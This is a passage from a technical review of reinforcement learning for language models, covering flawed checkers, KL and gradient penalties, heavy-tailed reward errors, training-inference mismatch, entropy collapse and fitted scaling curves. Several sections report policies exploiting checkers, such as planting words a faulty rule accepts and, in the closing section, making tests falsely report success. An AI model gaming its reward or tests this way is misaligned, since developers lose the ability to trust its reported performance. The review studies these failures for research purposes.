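| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |

The product is slightly negative for the best result and more negative for the worst. A common phrase that tends to appear with wrong answers comes to dominate the responses and destroys accuracy, while a rarer one disappears as correct answers spread. Phrases that tend to appear with correct answers spread along with them, and accuracy plateaus whether the phrases are rare or common at the start. Even the rare and common phrases differed only within a narrow range, from 5% to 15% of the initial responses.

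Whether the policy exploits an error also depends on how often the checker makes it. When the "python" rule accepted wrong answers only half the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. *Checking the Checkers* attributes the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated with the correct checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the planted error occurs. A simpler explanation is that a correct answer always earns 1, while a wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.5 on average, so only correct answers maximise the proxy reward. This is still true at 80%, but the difference in reward is small enough to make learning slow.

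A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trains. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepts approximate answers and halved its range, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse policies. One likely reason is that a policy whose answers vary is accepted most often when they are centred on the middle of the accepted range. That middle is the correct answer only when the range is symmetric.

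The starting policy also affects the outcome. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the planted error had no effect on it. But approximate checking made the same model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

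All of these results come from one arithmetic task with artificial errors, and the effects of natural errors vary more. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in Zhang's runs, weak unit tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on held-out tasks almost unchanged. However, the same review lists several runs with language models as judges in which the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy stalled or collapsed, in one case for 5 of 10 random seeds.

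### Refreshing the reward

Developers can try to keep the proxy accurate by correcting it as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit of refitting the reward model. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model fitted to the current policy's responses. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

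$$k\cdot R_{\text{PPO}}(d/k)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

Refitting thus adds $b\,d\log k$ but doesn't change $a$, which includes the loss from independent noise. The formula also implies that the peak is $k$ times as high and occurs at $k$ times the value of $d$. The peak can't keep growing with $k$ indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large $k$, but they did not test this.

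Egashira and colleagues also alternated between a flawed checker and the correct one during training. When one step in ten used the correct checker, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" rule, training still collapsed at that frequency, but not when every second step used the correct checker. A wrong answer containing "python" receives an average reward of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. These results agree with those from the runs in which the rule fired only some of the time.

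The policy usually kept the planted word even when alternation worked. It learned to combine the word with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then accepted everything and provided no gradient, so all further learning came from the correct checker. A developer who counted only how often the exploit appeared would have wrongly concluded that alternation had failed.

Alternation has the advantage of a perfect checker. Refitting relies on new human comparisons, which contain annotators' errors, and the refitted model can acquire new weaknesses. Experiments on refitting also need to separate its effect from those of other changes. DeepSeekMath's iterative GRPO, for example, refits the reward model but also resets the KL penalty's reference policy, which can raise the true reward by itself.

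### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty fails to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate if the reward model's errors have a *heavy tail*. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Very rare responses can then score so high that producing them slightly more often raises the average reward substantially while barely increasing the KL divergence.

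Suppose, for example, that under the reference policy an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t\ge1$. The average error above $t$ is then $2t$. Now raise the total probability of those responses to $10/t$, keeping their relative frequencies and scaling down all the others. This adds about $2t\times10/t=20$ to the expected proxy reward, whatever $t$ is:

| $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence |
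|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 20 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 20 | 0.00015 |

In the last row, 99.999% of responses come from the reference policy's usual behaviour, so true quality can hardly have changed if it lies between 0 and 1. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, moving 1% of responses above $t=1{,}000$ would gain only 10 and have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

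The standard guarantee requires the objective to be bounded above, and this condition fails when the proxy's scores have a heavy tail. The KL-regularised optimum would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, but its normalising sum is then infinite for every $\beta>0$, so there is no optimal policy for training to converge to.

The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that gradient steps find them. Any bound on the reward removes the problem, so it doesn't arise with pass-or-fail checkers. Strictly speaking, it doesn't arise for any model with a length limit either, because the number of possible responses is finite. But their scores could still be heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

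Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on sampled text mostly looked light-tailed, although one test with random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence.

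They also prove that if errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall instead. If their proxies were light-tailed too, the independence assumption probably failed, since a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on the responses that training favours.

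### From flat optima to accurate rewards

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose steering the policy towards regions where the proxy is accurate, wherever those regions are. Ideally, training would maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's responses. Measuring that loss requires new labels, so they penalise the squared length of the policy gradient instead. They argue that flat maxima of the proxy are less likely to be mistakes than sharp ones.

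The proof concerns a policy that outputs a vector of numbers, $a=\mu_\theta+Z$, where the weights $\theta$ determine the mean $\mu_\theta$ and $Z$ is Gaussian noise of fixed size. It has four steps:

1. A maximum is flat if changing the weights by up to some distance lowers the expected proxy reward by at most a small amount $h$. Changing the weights moves the mean action, so the expected proxy also falls by at most $h$ when the mean moves by up to some distance $D$.
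2. If the proxy is smooth in the action with constant $L$, its slope at the mean action is then at most $G=\frac hD+\frac{LD}2+L\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$. A steeper slope would make the reward fall by more than $h$ within the distance $D$.
3. Two actions form a *sharp pair* if they lie within $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. No sharp pair can lie entirely within $\rho=\frac1L(\frac K\delta-G)$ of the mean, provided this is positive. The probability of drawing one is therefore at most $2P(\|Z\|>\rho)$.
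4. Suppose the true reward is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. The true gap within a sharp pair is then at most $\lambda\delta$, so the proxy must be wrong about it whenever $K>\lambda\delta$.

The last step leads to a lower bound on the excess Bradley-Terry loss, which is the proxy's loss minus that of the true reward:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(\lambda\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

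The excess loss is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. For a sharp pair, these probabilities differ by at least $\sigma(K)-\sigma(\lambda\delta)$, and by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this difference. If $K=2$ and $\lambda\delta=0.2$, for example, the probabilities differ by at least 0.33, so the KL divergence for each sharp pair is at least about 0.22. If a tenth of pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least about 0.022.

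This bound shows that a proxy with sharp pairs is inaccurate. The method relies on the converse, which is false because a proxy without sharp pairs can also be inaccurate. For example, suppose two distant responses have a true gap of 2 and the proxy reverses it. There is no sharp pair, yet the excess loss on this comparison is 1.52. Making the policy flatter therefore lowers the minimum error that the bound guarantees, but does not limit the actual error.

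### How the gradient penalty works

Differentiating half the squared gradient gives the Hessian times the gradient, and a program can estimate this product from two gradients. It samples and scores responses and computes the gradient $g_1$ of the training loss. It then moves the weights by $\varepsilon g_1$, computes a second gradient $g_2$, restores the weights, and updates them with

$$g_1+\gamma\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

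Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The mathematics runs used $\gamma=\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, for which the formula reduces to $g_2$, so they followed the gradient at slightly worse weights, much as sharpness-aware minimisation does. A policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

To save time, the program reuses the same responses for $g_2$ without correcting for the changed weights. This shortcut loses part of the Hessian. In the one-logit example it loses all of it, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and $g_2$ equals $g_1$. Any benefit in a real network must therefore come from parts of the curvature that this example lacks, such as how the weights determine the logits. When Ackermann and colleagues sampled new responses for $g_2$, the best win rate over four penalty strengths was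 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for the shortcut. They ran only one seed per setting, but the result gives little reason to think that the method works because it penalises the exact quantity in the theory.

Even an exact penalty leaves every stationary point of the proxy in place, because the penalty's gradient is proportional to the Hessian times the proxy's gradient, which is zero at those points. The penalty can only change which stationary point the training path approaches.

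### Reference resets

*Reference resets*, an earlier method, use a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{ir/\beta}$. A fixed reference with a weaker penalty of $\beta/i$ has the same optimum, so in theory resets have no advantage over weakening the penalty.

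On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, a run with $\beta=0.3$ and a reset every 200 steps had a much higher gold reward by step 1,200 than a run with a fixed penalty of 0.06, at about the same proxy reward. Gradually lowering the penalty helped less than resetting. Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but brought no improvement for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

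Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatness. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm and the reward model's loss on the current responses fell together. This is consistent with their theory, but both quantities also depend on the time since the last reset, so the curves do not show that one caused the other.

### Results against a KL penalty

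The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on two tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the score is the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference responses, and the same model labelled the comparisons for the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score is true accuracy, and the reward came from either a rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as judge:

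| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
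| GSM8K with rule, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. Its advantage was largest when the judge gave the reward, where unpenalised training cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Even with the penalty, the judge worked less well than the rule. The 0.5B model reached 41.0% accuracy with the judge and the penalty, and 52.1% with the rule and no penalty.

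The comparison between the gradient penalty and the KL penalty is less controlled on GSM8K than on AlpacaFarm. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method and repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline with two more seeds. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets did slightly better than either penalty when the reward model was most accurate. On GSM8K, the researchers carried both penalty strengths over from other experiments, and the gradient-penalty runs used a higher learning rate.

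### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes vectors with Gaussian noise, so applying it to text requires a measure of distance between responses. If distance is the number of changed characters, the true reward is sharp, because changing one digit of a correct answer drops it from 1 to 0, and an accurate checker must be sharp too. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a distance based on meaning, under which two differently formatted versions of an answer are close and two different answers are far apart. The theory then covers exploits based on formatting, like those of the judge in their runs, but not a proxy that consistently scores the wrong content higher.

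Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty could lead a policy into a region that is flat but wrong, where a low gradient norm would be misleading. They had not seen such a case and knew of no proxy with this property. The checker that rewards planted words is one. Once every response contains "Certainly" or "python", the checker accepts all of them, so small changes to the weights leave the reward at 1 and the region is perfectly flat. With "python", almost all the answers in that region are wrong. A gradient penalty would not push the policy out of the region. Whether it would keep the policy from getting there is unknown, because neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Egashira and colleagues tested a gradient penalty with planted errors.

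### What each remedy guarantees

Early stopping has a statistical guarantee if developers choose the checkpoint by its true reward. If they collect 1,000 true-reward scores between 0 and 1 for each of 100 checkpoints, the checkpoint with the highest average has a true reward within 0.13 of the best checkpoint's with 95% probability. Choosing by the proxy has no such guarantee, because the proxy may keep rising long after the true reward has peaked.

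If rewards are bounded, a KL penalty limits how much true reward the policy can lose, even when no true scores are available. When the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from the reference has a true reward at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ below the reference's. If the policy also scores at least as well as the reference on the objective with penalty coefficient $\beta$, then $\beta K\le\sqrt{K/2}$, so its true reward is at most $1/(2\beta)$ below the reference's. Limiting the loss to 0.1 with this bound requires $\beta=5$, which permits hardly any learning. At $\beta=0.04$ the bound is 12.5, which is uninformative because the true reward cannot fall by more than 1.

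| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Nearly the best checkpoint of the run | True scores for each checkpoint | Better policies the run never reached |
| KL penalty | True reward at most $1/(2\beta)$ below the start | Bounded rewards, and a large $\beta$ | Heavy tails; exploits close to the reference |
| Reward refreshes | No general guarantee for the true reward | New, accurate labels on current responses | Errors that annotators share; exploits between refreshes |
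| Gradient penalty | No guarantee for the true reward | A smooth proxy and a Lipschitz true reward, for the theory | Regions that are flat but wrong |

Of the four methods, the gradient penalty has the weakest guarantee but the best results in these experiments when compared with a KL penalty. This is possible because the KL penalty guarantees nothing at the strengths developers use. The methods are easy to combine, and the AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping with every penalty. Only early stopping and reward refreshes can use new information about the true reward. A KL or gradient penalty changes how the policy moves under the existing proxy, so if a wrong answer is easy to reach and lies in a flat region, neither penalty provides a signal that the answer is wrong.

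## Reports from large training runs

Most of the controlled experiments on corrupted and exploited rewards ran for a few hundred to a few thousand steps on modest-sized models. Developers train for much longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The paper's own experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for the longest run.

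Large runs are expensive, so developers rarely repeat them, and they often change many settings between runs. They also publish selectively. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small-budget runs, describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. A report from a large run therefore usually records how one recipe performed, and seldom shows why it worked. Some reports include ablations, in which developers change one setting and train again, and these are better evidence.

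### Stale samples

The policy gradient requires responses sampled from the current policy $\pi$, but when developers take several gradient steps on each batch, or run sampling and training in parallel, the responses come from an older policy $\mu$.

Suppose that in the one-logit example the old policy succeeded with probability 0.5 and the current one succeeds with probability 0.9. Averaging $(r-b)\nabla\log\pi$ over the old responses, with the old success rate as the baseline $b$, gives a slope of 0.25. The correct slope is 0.09. Importance weighting removes this bias by multiplying each response's contribution by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$:

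$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The weights here are 1.8 for the good answer and 0.2 for the bad one, and the weighted average is exactly 0.09.

The drawback is variance, because a response's weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with standard deviation $s$ over $T$ tokens, the average squared weight is about $e^{s^2T}$, and a batch must be larger by roughly that factor to be equally informative. For 10,000 tokens, the factor is 2.7 at $s=0.01$ and about 8,100 at $s=0.03$.

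Practical methods accept some bias to avoid this. Truncated importance sampling caps each weight at a constant, and masked importance sampling drops responses whose weight exceeds it. PPO's clipping acts on individual tokens. Most algorithms also weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product of the ratios for the whole response.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, work out when token-level weights are justified. Write the ratio for token $t$ as $1+\delta_t$. Then

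$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side, multiplied by the reward, is the token-level policy gradient. The approximation leaves out products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$, which add up over a long response. If 1,000 tokens all have a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation 1.100. If they all have a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation only 2.

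The Qwen team compared training methods on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its subnetworks (the *experts*) for each token. They used 4,096 mathematics problems and 1,024 responses per gradient step. When every step used fresh responses, plain policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method. When they took two or four steps per batch of responses, training collapsed early unless they used both clipping and *Routing Replay*, which makes the training software reuse the experts chosen earlier. At eight steps per batch, only the version of Routing Replay that reused the sampling software's choice of experts stayed stable. Routing Replay also introduces a bias, because the policy it trains differs slightly from the one that would choose its experts freely.

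Khatri and colleagues' results partly conflict with this. Their recipe, ScaleRL, uses a loss called CISPO, which caps the importance weights but never drops a token's gradient. Zheng and colleagues warn that CISPO's lack of clipping can make training unstable. In ScaleRL, the policy could be up to eight updates ahead of the one that generated the responses, yet training was stable for 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model and 50,000 on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. The studies differ in their models, data and number formats. Khatri and colleagues also sent new weights to the sampling software after every update, even in the middle of a response. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

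Clipping can also affect where training ends up. Khatri and colleagues found that, with DAPO's loss, the reward at which training levelled off rose and then fell as they increased the upper clipping limit. This can happen because clipping biases the gradient estimate, and a biased estimate can average to zero at a policy where the true gradient is not zero.

### Mismatch between sampling and training software

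Even with one gradient step per batch, the responses may not come from quite the policy that training updates. Developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two hold the same weights but perform the arithmetic differently, so rounding gives them slightly different probabilities. Zheng and colleagues separate this effect from staleness by writing each token's weight as

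$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{numerical mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the sampling and training software compute from the same old weights. Standard GRPO includes only the second factor. When the Qwen team left out the first one in a run with fresh responses, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Their setup made the mismatch unusually large, because the sampling software used 8-bit numbers and the training software 16-bit ones.

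*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to BF16's coarse rounding. The next number after 1 that the format can represent is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format with a narrower range but finer steps. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

To test the effect on training, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem sometimes, a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them:

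| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% in two training frameworks | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token weights | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masked response weights | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with response weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

This is a rare case where a language model behaved much as the tabular theorems predict. The selected problems had good coverage and high reward variance, so flat regions should not have held training back, and they didn't when the gradients were accurate. The failures in BF16 came from inaccurate gradient estimates. Accuracy on the training problems doesn't measure generalisation, but the FP16 run also scored higher on AIME 2024, with 39% against 34% for the stable BF16 run.

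Under FP16, the algorithms performed almost identically, so some published comparisons between GRPO variants may measure how well each variant tolerates rounding errors. Qi and colleagues also saw more stable training with FP16 in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and faster gains in a 14-billion-parameter dense model. However, most of their experiments used the small model and eight GPUs.

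The mismatch grew before every collapse, so it is a useful warning sign, but a policy that is breaking down for another reason might also produce a growing mismatch. The evidence that precision matters comes from experiments that changed it. Keeping BF16 for training but sampling in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, though sampling took nearly three times as long.

### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a policy's next choice, $H=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is zero when the policy is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. *Entropy collapse* is a fall to nearly zero during training. To see when entropy falls, change each logit by a small amount $dz_y$. The probabilities change by $d\pi(y)=\pi(y)\,(dz_y-\mathbb{E}[dz])$, so

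$$dH=-\sum_yd\pi(y)\log\pi(y)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\,dz_y\big).$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, use the policy-gradient update for a tabular policy, $dz_y=\eta\,\pi(y)A(y)$, where $A(y)$ is the advantage. Under this update, entropy falls when the likely responses have high advantages, and rises when training reinforces a rare response. In an on-policy run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves.

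Some fall in entropy is expected when training succeeds. In the one-logit example, entropy changes at the rate $-z\,p^2(1-p)^2$, so it rises until the success rate reaches 1/2 and falls afterwards. But entropy also falls when a policy settles on a second-best answer because that answer started out more likely than the best one.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Validation performance $R$ closely followed

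$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depended on the model and data. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve on one model. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Setting $H=0$ gives a predicted ceiling of $b-a$.

The fit does not show that entropy limits performance. Entropy falls and performance rises during any successful run, and a curve with two free constants can fit many pairs of quantities that move this way. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal. In a counterexample from Khatri and colleagues, runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at every step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on other benchmarks throughout. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also cites conflicting findings, including work in which deliberately minimising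 entropy improved performance.

Entropy and flat regions are still linked. With a pass-or-fail reward, the variance on a prompt is at most the entropy of the whole response divided by $4\log2\approx2.77$, because the response determines the reward and so the reward's entropy cannot exceed the response's. The gradient is therefore at most $B\sqrt{H_{\text{response}}/2.77}$, with $B$ again bounding the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) similarly argues that low entropy limits the gradient norm. But training logs usually show the average entropy per token, which can look negligible while the policy still gives many different answers. At 0.01 nats (units of entropy) per token, a 5,000-token response has about 50 nats, and the bound stops being useful above 0.69.

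Clipping can speed up entropy collapse. The usual upper limit on the probability ratio restrains unlikely tokens but not likely ones, so it mostly removes updates that would have raised entropy. DAPO's *clip-higher* raises this limit, and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that this preserves some of those updates. Clip-higher can't help when training takes only one step per batch, because the ratio is then always 1.

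*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the clipping limits in GRPO and found that performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. A policy that chooses too randomly rarely completes a correct line of reasoning. Very low entropy stalls learning, and it is also associated with worse calibration. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well when the collapse was more severe.

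Cui and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by limiting updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov drops the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training framework, lists the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 |
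| Clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 |

The average gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger gains at 32 billion parameters suggest that the model could do better than its plateau under ordinary GRPO, so $b-a$ can be a ceiling only for training without such interventions.

### Fitted curves and ceilings

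Khatri and colleagues fit a different curve, which relates performance to compute. If $R_0$ is the initial pass rate on held-out problems and $R_C$ the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, then

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. On a logarithmic compute axis the curve is S-shaped. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rose almost linearly. These are the fitted values for several versions of ScaleRL on mathematics:

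| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, batch size 768, responses up to about 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Same as the first, with responses up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Three repeated runs of the basic recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a developer who compared these settings in short runs would have picked smaller batches and shorter responses, which have a lower ceiling.

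For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. This result is useful for planning but is a weak test of the ceiling, because the curve with fitted values $B=1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$ reaches 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. The remaining rise is at most 0.03 in pass rate, not much more than the margin of error.

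The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, $R_C=A-D/C^B$, to the same run. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off, so it was clearly the better predictor. But the program that fitted the S-shaped curve considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0.

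At high compute, the S-shaped formula implies that the distance from the ceiling shrinks like $1/C^B$, with $B$ ranging from 1.09 to 2.44 in the larger runs. In the one-logit example, the failure rate falls like $1/t$ under REINFORCE and $1/t^2$ under idealised GRPO with a clean checker. The exponents in the runs and the example are similar, but this is weak support for the theory, because the fits measure distance from an estimated ceiling and the theorems measure it from the best possible reward.

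A fitted ceiling is not evidence that training has converged to an optimum, or even to a stationary point. Suppose 65% of prompts start with a success rate of 10% and the rest start at one in a million, and each prompt has its own logit. Under gradient flow on expected reward, the average success rate reaches 0.65 after 1,000 units of time and is still 0.65 after 900,000. An S-shaped curve fitted during this plateau would have a ceiling of 0.65, but shortly after a million units the average rises to nearly 1.

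In real runs, the ceiling also moves when the task stays the same. In the early experiments with the 8B model, computing the final layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so 0.52 can't have been the best the model could achieve on those problems. Yet when Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, every version had nearly the same ceiling, and the choices mainly affected speed. Their claim that settings such as advantage normalisation only affect speed therefore holds for a recipe that is already stable, but may not hold for others.

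Zheng and colleagues offer better evidence of a shared limit. They started reinforcement learning from three versions of a small model, each fine-tuned on responses from a different stronger model, and all three reached similar final accuracy. In their 30-billion-parameter experiments, stable runs also peaked at similar levels whether they used fresh or stale samples. This suggests that once the gradient estimates are accurate enough, the base model and the training problems largely determine the plateau. The results don't show that the runs found the same policy, and the three benchmarks have only 90 problems in total.

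The Qwen team found that dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, lowered accuracy, which they attribute to the bias it introduces. ScaleRL instead reports that switching to this method changed the performance ceiling by no more than the margin of error.

Short ablations can also miss instability. Khatri and colleagues' GRPO-like baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's recipe after about 6,000. In both cases a growing share of responses reached the length limit before finishing. At a batch size of 768, training usually broke down once this share reached 10% to 15%. In the stable 8B runs it stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. GSPO, which weights whole responses instead of tokens, performed nearly as well as CISPO in the shorter comparisons, but several longer GSPO runs diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint restored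 stable training in the 8B runs but not in the Scout run.

### Reward hacking in developers' runs

A reward curve can also look good because the policy has learned to exploit the checker. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. DeepSeek reports that it chose not to use neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning training partly because of reward hacking at large scale.

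Anthropic's most detailed account is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took coding environments known to be exploitable from Anthropic's own production training, and told the model about possible exploits through synthetic documents or prompts. The model then learned to use the exploits during reinforcement learning. Because of this preparation, the point at which hacking appeared is little evidence of when, or how often, it would appear in an ordinary run. The start of hacking can't be detected from the reward, because a program that makes the tests falsely report success earns the same reward as one that solves the problem.

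The same problem limits what the fitted curves can show. Khatri and colleagues measured $R_C$ on problems held out from training, but they marked the answers with the same kind of automatic checker that supplied the reward. If the policy had learned to give wrong answers that the checker accepted, the held-out pass rate and the fitted ceiling would both have risen.
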